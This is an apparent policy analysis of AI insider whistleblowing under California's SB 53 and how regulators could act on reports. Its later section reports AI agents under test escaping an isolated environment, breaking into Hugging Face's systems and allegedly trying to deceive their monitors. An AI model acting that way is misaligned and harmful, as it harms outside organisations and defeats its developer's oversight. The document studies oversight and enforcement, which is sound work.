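# Whether regulators can receive and act on reports from AI insiders

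## What has to happen between an insider's report and a regulator's action

An insider report is information about danger or lawbreaking that a current or former worker of an AI developer gives to a public body. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, run most of the tests on them and choose when to release them, so the people who first notice that something is wrong tend to work there. Several governments now ask those people to come forward. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, gives some of them a protected route to the state's Attorney General. The European Commission's AI Office has a whistleblower tool. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to write in, anonymously if they prefer, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models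 are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Those sources went to a journalist, and it is unclear whether going to a government would have done more.

In a hypothetical case, a safety evaluator works for a large AI company in California. The company's newest model scored high enough on her tests that the company's own rules require a filter to block answers about making dangerous pathogens. The filter is not ready, but from the meetings she attends, she believes the company will release the model in three weeks anyway. Her manager has told her that the problem is being handled. She is thinking of writing to the government.

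The model in her case is a frontier model, one of the largest and most expensive to train. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data until it performs well. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The evaluator does pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model before the public gets it to learn whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into computers on its own or escape its developer's control.

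The company's rules are its safety framework, a published document that sets out which test results count as alarming and what the company will do about them. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories (cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), with safeguards tied to the tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told the reporters.

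### From the letter to an order

For the evaluator's letter to change anything, several steps must happen within three weeks. The letter has to reach a body that has authority over the problem and a law to act under. That body's staff must then pick it out from everything else they receive, check the technical claim, obtain the company's own evidence and get an order that makes the company change its plans.

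Authority comes first, because an agency can act only within its remit. These are the bodies that matter here:

- The California Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, takes reports from AI workers and is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for wildfires and earthquakes, collects the incident notices that AI developers must file.
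- The New York attorney general runs a whistleblower portal that is open to AI workers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors and pays for tips that lead to large penalties.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government and enforces no law.
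- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models within the Commerce Department, has a new name (CAISSI), $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects nuclear power plants.
- The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and oversees their makers.

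Sending a letter to the wrong body delays any action by days at best. The UK institute could probably understand the evaluator's test results better than a state prosecutor could, but it cannot order her company to do anything.

The insider has a fairly good legal basis for her report. SB 53 makes the company's framework binding, so a missing safeguard may break state law as well as company policy.

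Regulators have to triage incoming reports by urgency, credibility and legal relevance, and a good report can be lost at this stage. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, cite about 24,980 tips to the SEC in the 2024 financial year and a critic's estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift them. That comes to between 500 and 830 tips per person per year, or two or three every working day. Only 47 people received awards that year, although this understates the number of useful tips, since an award comes only after a sanction. An AI office may get far fewer reports, but the evaluator's will at first look much like one from a disgruntled former colleague. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the triage of incident information among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

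Then someone has to check the claim. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the office must understand what the report means, test whether it is true and work out what to do about it. In the evaluator's case, an official would want to know whether the model crosses the framework's threshold, whether her test measures what it should, and whether some other safeguard already does the filter's job. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies hold much of the expertise for this. An agency can borrow some from a testing institute if the institute has staff to spare and access to an unreleased model.

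An insider's notes might start an inquiry, but an agency confronting a large company will want the company's own records and needs legal power to demand them. Even then, the company may hand over little. California is suing OpenAI over a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems, and it alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with almost nothing beyond public material, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has ruled on that allegation.

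If the records arrive and support her report, a fine would not directly hold back the release, because the company can release the model and pay later. She needs an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or a stop order from the regulator. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended an emergency shutdown power for state officials, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. That power is still only a recommendation, and it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has already gone wrong, which is later than the point at which she needs the regulator to act.

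The evaluator has 21 days. If she spends two weeks taking legal advice, which would be sensible, the agency has one week for everything else. The cases that Beri and Baker collected moved much more slowly. At least 67% of their whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was reasonably prompt given that the wrongdoing typically went on for about three years.

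A report leads to action only if all seven requirements are met. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that all seven are met is then 0.8^7, or about 21%. If one is impossible, the chance is zero, even if the other six are certain. A new hotline therefore won't lead to action if the agency behind it cannot demand documents. In practice, the requirements are not independent, because an office with good engineers will probably be better at triage, at checking reports and at knowing which documents to ask for.

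A company may give in before the whole chain is complete. A call from a state lawyer might get the company to finish the filter, whatever the state's formal powers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, puts much of his hope in objecting staff, investigative journalists and public criticism, because he expects that governments will often be too slow. All of these can work on a company that cares about its reputation or wants to keep its staff. If the company refuses, the agency has to rely on its legal powers, and it can't act if it lacks even one of the powers it needs.

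### Protecting the reporter and acting on the report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. That definition does not address the model. If the evaluator's employer fires her for writing, her retaliation complaint will concern why she lost her job and what the company owes her, not whether the model is safe. She could win back pay a year later even if nobody had followed up her report and the public had been using the model all along. It is also possible that an agency would stop the release and she would still lose her career.

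Much lawmaking deals with the insider's side of the problem. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Protection from retaliation helps regulators act, because fear keeps people from reporting. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known cases in which somebody did report, and found retaliation in 57–67% of them. Doubt that anyone would act on the report weighed against reporting in at least 40% of cases, almost as often as fear of retaliation, which did so in at least 43%. A protection law doesn't address that doubt, and the sample leaves out everyone whom it kept from reporting. AI staff seem to share it. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier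 lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. They do not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the support organisation that ran the survey, so the result deserves some caution.

### A broken rule and a danger that breaks none

If the company's framework had never mentioned a filter, the model would be just as dangerous and its release would still be three weeks away, but the evaluator could not point to a rule that the company was about to break.

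California's general whistleblower law would not protect her in this version, because it covers reports of violations but not of serious risks that break no law. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the law's most important gap. SB 53 partly closes it for staff who work on the most serious risks. But the Attorney General still has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, so the evaluator may have the right to report a danger that no official has clear power to stop.

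The line between the two versions depends largely on how the company wrote its own framework. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing models without the risk tiers that its framework promises. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. Whoever is right, a company that had promised less would have given its critics fewer grounds for an accusation. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten subjects, so it can't be empty, but the company still decides how specific its commitments are.

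The timing is awkward even in the original version. SB 53 protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer "has violated" the law, but three weeks before the release the company has planned a violation and may not have committed one yet. The evaluator's lawyer would look for something that has already happened, such as a false public statement about the safeguards, or would rely on the danger itself.

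### Release and internal use

The evaluator is counting down to deployment, the day outside users get the model. Testing and use inside the company are internal use. Researchers often call this "internal deployment" but define its scope differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work in the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

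The company may well be using her model internally already, and internal use can be riskier than external use. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. A filter on pathogen questions does little to reduce these risks.

A release brings users, outside researchers and press coverage, while internal use gives a regulator nothing to observe. Internal use also has no launch date, so an official who hears that engineers rely on a model more every month has no deadline and must decide when that reliance became too much. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 covers models that a company uses "extensively" inside but does not define the word. The law has still advanced since April 2025, when *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found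 that governance of internal use "appears absent". California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes a debate among insiders over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and quotes Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the evaluator's letter led her company to cancel the release but keep using the model internally, the agency could claim success while much of the risk remained.

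### What an insider can add

Regulators already receive many documents from developers. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The evaluator's company could therefore wait until release day to publish, and an official who relied on that report would learn of the missing filter, if at all, only once the public had the model. Incident notices come later still, and an unfinished filter does not count as an incident. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and three of the four kinds of incident on the statutory list involve harm that has already occurred.

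So the evaluator's first contribution is an early date. She can also supply detail that summaries leave out, especially about internal use. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about it. Their list of useful disclosures, most of which an employee on the right team could provide in an afternoon, includes how long models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the company's monitoring.

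Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. An insider can break the circle by telling the agency what to ask for. An agency with no inside information can only ask a company for its safety records in general, and it will get whatever the company's lawyers choose to provide. After the evaluator's letter, it can ask for the results of one test on one date and the minutes of the meeting that discussed the filter. A vague answer to such a specific demand is much easier to challenge.

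The evaluator may also be wrong. Another team may have built a different safeguard that the framework accepts, and her manager's assurance may have been true. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported, but the sample includes only successful reports, so it cannot show how often sincere insiders are mistaken. The evaluator knows her test results firsthand, but the legal case depends on the decision to release without the filter, which she has pieced together from meetings and from what colleagues told her.

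## Reports to the California Attorney General under SB 53

California is the obvious place for the evaluator to report first, because her employer is there and SB 53 lists the Attorney General among the people she may tell. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code that sets developers' duties and a chapter to the Labor Code that protects workers who report developers. The two chapters define some of the same terms differently, which affects who can safely report.

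### Who may report what

The Labor Code chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of any law, including SB 53. Neither law protects contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

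| Who reports | A danger that breaks no law | A violation of law, including SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee | Protected, if the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

The evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. If she ran the same tests on the same model for an outside firm, she would be in the bottom row. It is unclear whether people further from the safety team are covered. The Institute thinks the definition could cover a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

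A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Information already available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so the evaluator's company might argue that its model's answers about pathogens only repeat what is in textbooks.

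The Institute points out that, under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. A cyberattack directed by a human is also excluded, whatever its size, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might be too. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, that an insider would need "a crystal ball" to know whether she was safe. That is a little overstated, because the Act requires reasonable cause, not proof. Still, a worker who has to estimate casualties before she knows whether the law protects her may well keep quiet.

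The two chapters differ most in how they define a critical safety incident. For developers, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code also counts thefts that result in damage to or loss of property. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody got hurt, the company would have no duty to report the theft to the state as an incident, but the staff whose job is to prevent such thefts could still be covered employees. The Labor Code definitions also apply to foundation models in general (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks), whereas the developers' chapter is about models above the 10^26 threshold. So work on a frontier developer's smaller models can also make someone a covered employee.

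The broader definition of an incident expands who may report more than what they may report. A security engineer could not base a report on the theft alone. He would have to connect it to a catastrophic risk or to a breach of SB 53, such as his company's failure to follow the cybersecurity practices that its safety framework must describe.

Earlier drafts of the bill also protected contractors, board members and company officers. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told its reporter that he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly. These concerns explain some caution about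 disclosures to the public, but they are a weaker reason to exclude contractors from a channel that leads only to government offices, particularly since companies often hire contractors to test their models.

Wiener defended SB 53 by saying that it protects reports about practices that break no law, which he called "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways have protected such reports for years, including reports by contractors. It also concluded that SB 53 offers almost no protection to people who report before harm occurs, but the law's text contradicts this. A covered employee may report a risk that is merely foreseeable, and any employee may report that a developer has broken its framework before anyone is hurt.

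Luskin (2025) criticized the Act in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed its recognition that AI workers need a secure channel and that workplaces should post their rights. Developers must display a notice of those rights or send one to every covered employee each year. If a worker shows that her report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the Institute expects will not deter companies with revenue in the hundreds of millions, although the worker's own lawsuit might. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, an opinion article, calls California's law imperfect but the "high-water mark" among the states.

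The number of companies the Act covers is uncertain. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute knew of two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That count is almost certainly too low now. Google and Meta pass the revenue test through their other businesses, so each becomes a large frontier developer once it starts a training run meant to exceed the computing threshold. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies such rules should cover among the choices California has to make. The Act creates no public register of developers, but an employee can check her company's website, where every large developer must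 publish a framework.

### From the hotline to the yearly summary

A covered employee may use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General runs under the Labor Code. The hotline serves workers in every industry, and the Attorney General must refer calls to the authority that should review them. For reports about a frontier developer, that will often be the Attorney General's own office, because only it can sue for penalties.

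The Act does not require the Attorney General to review a covered employee's report, reply to the employee or decide anything by a given date. The Attorney General "may" pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Oddly, the evaluator's employer would owe her more than the Attorney General would. SB 53 requires a large developer to have an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send anyone who uses it a monthly update on what the company has found and done, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. The launch is 21 days away, so the first update might arrive after it.

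The Office of Emergency Services has a firmer duty to review incident reports, but only those from developers. It "shall" review those reports and "may" review reports from members of the public, so it does not have to read one from an employee. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who advises on AI legislation, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that technology lobbyists ask state legislators to replace "shall" with "may". It is not clear that anyone did so here, and an office that expects many public complaints has a legitimate reason to want some discretion.

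Around the time the Act took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a note for company lawyers, told developers to use the contact details on the office's website because the official reporting system was not ready. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* now invites developers and the public to submit incidents confidentially through a secure portal.

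The portal would be of little use to the evaluator, because an unfinished filter is not a critical safety incident. The incident most likely to give early warning is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. This counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority instead of the usual 15 days. An employee who believes her company has missed either deadline can report that as a violation.

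Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so neither journalists nor the company can obtain them with a records request. But the Institute notes that the law does not require the state's reporting channels to be anonymous or confidential. New York's portal for AI workers is confidential, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns companies to expect more investigations as a result.

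From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, anonymized and aggregated. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. These summaries should show whether anybody uses the channels. But the Attorney General's summary only has to cover reports that the office "reviewed" since the last one, so it can omit reports that nobody has opened. It can also omit violations that other employees report under the general whistleblower law.

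Little will be known about how the reporting channel is used until the first summary comes out. No covered employee's report under SB 53 appears to have become public, but the records exemption makes this expected, so it is not evidence that the office has received none. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an intrusion that had already happened, so it does not show whether a report from inside a company can arrive in time.

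### Who would read the letter

Both offices belong to large organisations. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), but about $2.4 billion of that is for grants and disaster funding. The Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice, for which the same budget proposed $1.3 billion. A little over half of that is for legal services, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). These figures do not show how many people could interpret the results of a pathogen test.

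Both offices have requested money specifically for SB 53. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* marked both requests "Approve as Budgeted" but gives no amounts or staff numbers. The plan is one chamber's negotiating position, not the final budget. Another Department of Justice request gives a rough idea of scale. The governor proposed three new posts and about $1.07 million in the first year, including outside consultants, for investigations and lawsuits against illegal online gambling. An SB 53 team of that size could probably handle a few good reports a year, but it would struggle with several at once or with a company that contested every document.

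Technical experts seem scarcer than lawyers. As of December 2025, the bill SB 69 would require the Attorney General to build internal AI expertise by July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 69* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford. Competition for such people is strong. Another co-author of *Trust but Verify* is now at Anthropic, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

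The Institute advises that both offices need access to specialists and should work closely together. The evaluator's report goes to the Attorney General's lawyers, but the state's technical knowledge of frontier models may well be in the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The Attorney General can forward her report there, but the Act leaves it to the two offices to arrange this quickly. The Act also directs the Office of Emergency Services to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which is sensible security but could slow down an official who wants to compare her account with her employer's.

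### If the company breaks its own framework

In the original version of the evaluator's case, the company would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for releasing the model without the filter its framework requires. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section names only large ones.

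The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so a release without a filter might be one violation or several.

The Act gives nobody the power to stop a release. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach, arguing that requiring disclosure instead of approval before launch leaves room for experiment and directs the rules at demonstrated risks. Wiener called the bill "light touch". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Act's main purpose as generating evidence for future policy, with the state checking what companies claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no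 systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". If ARI is right, reports like the evaluator's are one of the main ways the state would learn of a breach.

SB 53 does not expressly authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a developer. Its section on developers' violations provides only for monetary penalties, and its detailed rules on injunctions are for workers. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, which the court must grant if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order.

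However, the Act also states that it does not limit remedies under other laws. The state would most likely use California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another statute as unlawful competition and allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop it. That law covers a company that "proposes to engage" in such a practice as well as one that already has. The state could therefore go to court before the launch and argue that releasing the model without the filter would break SB 53, and therefore the Unfair Competition Law.

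The Attorney General may therefore be able to act on a planned breach even though the evaluator is not clearly protected for reporting it. The evaluator's lawyer might solve this problem by arguing that the breach occurred when the company decided to release the model, before the launch. A framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards as part of deciding to deploy a model. If executives have already approved the release without that review, the company may have broken its framework weeks before any customer gets access.

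The company could reasonably argue that the Legislature chose fines as the remedy when a company violates its framework, and that a court should not add a harsher one. A judge asked to halt a launch before trial would also consider how likely the state was to win and what each side would lose by waiting. The evaluator's letter would not settle those questions, so the state would need the test results, the minutes of the meeting and an expert prepared to explain under oath why the missing filter matters. The Act helps slightly by requiring a company that redacts a published framework or report to keep the unredacted information for five years, but the state would still have to obtain it.

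The company might also change the rule. A large developer may modify its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The evaluator's company could delete the filter requirement today, release the model in three weeks and publish the new framework a week later. The state would argue that a company must comply with its published framework until it publishes another, because the Act requires it to write, publish and comply with the same document. That seems the better reading, but the text does not settle the point, and a dispute about it could easily continue past the model's release.

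So an injunction looks legally possible, though the argument appears untested and the state would have to move unusually fast to win one before the launch.

### If the danger breaks no law

If the framework never mentioned a filter, the evaluator can report only the danger itself. SB 53 still protects her as a covered employee if that danger amounts to a catastrophic risk. Authors writing for the Institute for Law & AI had urged protection for reports of dangers that violate no company policy when California's expert group was drafting its report for the governor.

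An insider who reports a danger that breaks no rule has fewer safe places to send her report than one who reports a violation. Outside the company, SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General or a "federal authority" about the danger. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The Act does not list the Office of Emergency Services. The general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation to that office, because it covers reports to any government agency, but it does not cover a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 also does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency, so people who take such a danger to a journalist, as Mills's sources did, cannot rely on the Act for protection.

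Even if she chooses correctly and the Attorney General's staff believe her, they have no framework violation to sue over, and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law would require some other unlawful or unfair practice. They can pass her letter on, but according to the Institute, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over risks of this kind.

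A determined state lawyer would then look for a violation that the evaluator had missed, but would be unlikely to find one in the framework itself. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company can meet that requirement with a fairly undemanding document.

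False statements are a more promising basis for enforcement. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the evaluator's warnings to her manager would make that exception harder to claim. If the company has already assured the public that the new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the state has a statement it can investigate immediately. If the company has said nothing yet, the first statement she could show to be false may not appear until it publishes its report on the model on release day.

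## State investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human direction.) Several states opened inquiries, and California sued OpenAI in November. No public evidence suggests that an employee's report prompted the inquiries or the lawsuit, but their timing shows how quickly a state can act against a frontier developer when it takes a danger seriously.

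The danger arose during internal use. According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment. A regulator that checked models only when they were about to be released would have been too late.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were involved, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The table counts days from that announcement, when the states learned whom to investigate.

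| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coalition of attorneys general writes to OpenAI | By 3 August | 13 |
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 24 August | 34 |
| California announces a formal investigation | By 6 September | Up to 47 |
| New York asks AI workers for reports | 17 September | 58 |
| California serves a subpoena | 30 September | 71 |
| California sues | 16 November | 118 |

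California probably served its subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, though press accounts put it in either September or October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that Attorney General Rob Bonta served it "yesterday" and announced the investigation "last month". The investigation dates from September, so the statement dates from October. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* dates the announcement of the subpoena to 1 October, and the October dates in the press seem to come from that announcement.

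In the first 21 days after OpenAI's announcement, the states' only known action was to send the company a letter. The evaluator has the same amount of time before her own company's launch. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the coalition that wrote the letter. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists 15 states, and Forkast adds Arkansas. Neither source lists California or New York. The timestamp on MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) shows that the letter was public by the evening of 3 August, US time.

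The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including records about unreleased models and testing procedures, and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions. They also told it to protect from retaliation any employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. That last demand is close to what the evaluator wants from a regulator, and it came within two weeks, but the states would have needed a court order to enforce it if OpenAI had refused.

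Later in August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI had other reasons. Its agents had just committed a widely reported attack, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

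Alabama issued the first known state subpoena, which Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced 37 days before California served its own. The state issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer law. An official who receives an insider's report may therefore be able to demand records even in a state without a law on frontier models, as long as the report can be connected to something the company told its customers.

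California may have started work well before it announced anything. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he had also called AI oversight a top priority and said his office was looking at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The suit still came almost four months after OpenAI's announcement.

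In some ways the evaluator's report would be harder to act on. OpenAI had publicly admitted the central fact, so nobody had to pick a tip out of a queue or work out whether the attack had happened. With the evaluator's report, officials would start with one employee's account of a decision that her company might deny having made. But the states had no launch date to beat, because the attack was over before any of them got involved, and lawyers preparing a large case against a rich company have good reason to take a few months. Courts can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency, and California does not appear to have asked for one, so it could probably go to court in fewer than 118 days. Alabama's 34 days is a more useful figure for the evaluator because it covers only the step of demanding documents, but it is still longer than she has.

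OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime. The Vanguard USA reported that by about the time of the suit, the company had opened GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to customers in one of its access programmes.

### What California claims

California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which is also the state's most likely route to an injunction in the evaluator's case. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible damage to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs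 the social value of unsafe testing.

Neither claim requires the state to prove a breach of SB 53, and that Act would not fit the July attack well. Most of the critical safety incidents it lists involve death or injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt. The remaining kind, a model that deceives its developer, might apply, because Bonta accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive the systems that monitor them. But OpenAI could contest every part of the definition. Using the general laws avoids that argument and lets the state ask for an injunction, which SB 53 does not expressly offer for developers' violations. However, the state has to persuade a judge that statements were misleading or that testing was unreasonably dangerous, which would be much harder than proving a missed filing deadline under SB 53.

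The nuisance claim could matter a great deal for dangers that break no specific rule. In the version of the evaluator's case where the company's framework never mentions a filter, the Attorney General had nothing obvious to sue over. If California's courts accept that unsafe testing of AI models can be a public nuisance, he would have grounds to sue regardless of what the framework said. But California is making this argument after an attack on an identifiable victim. It would find it much harder to persuade a judge that a model is a nuisance before the model has harmed anyone.

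The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks abatement, which is an order to end the nuisance, as well as injunctions and the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition. It also seeks disgorgement, which means giving up profits made from the misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the state has left room to add up to 100 others.

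The size of the penalties would depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each person who had relied on a misleading statement, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant. Disgorgement is also hard to estimate, because it isn't obvious what profit a company makes from testing an unreleased model. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would do more for safety than a small fine, but the court would need technical help to write it well.

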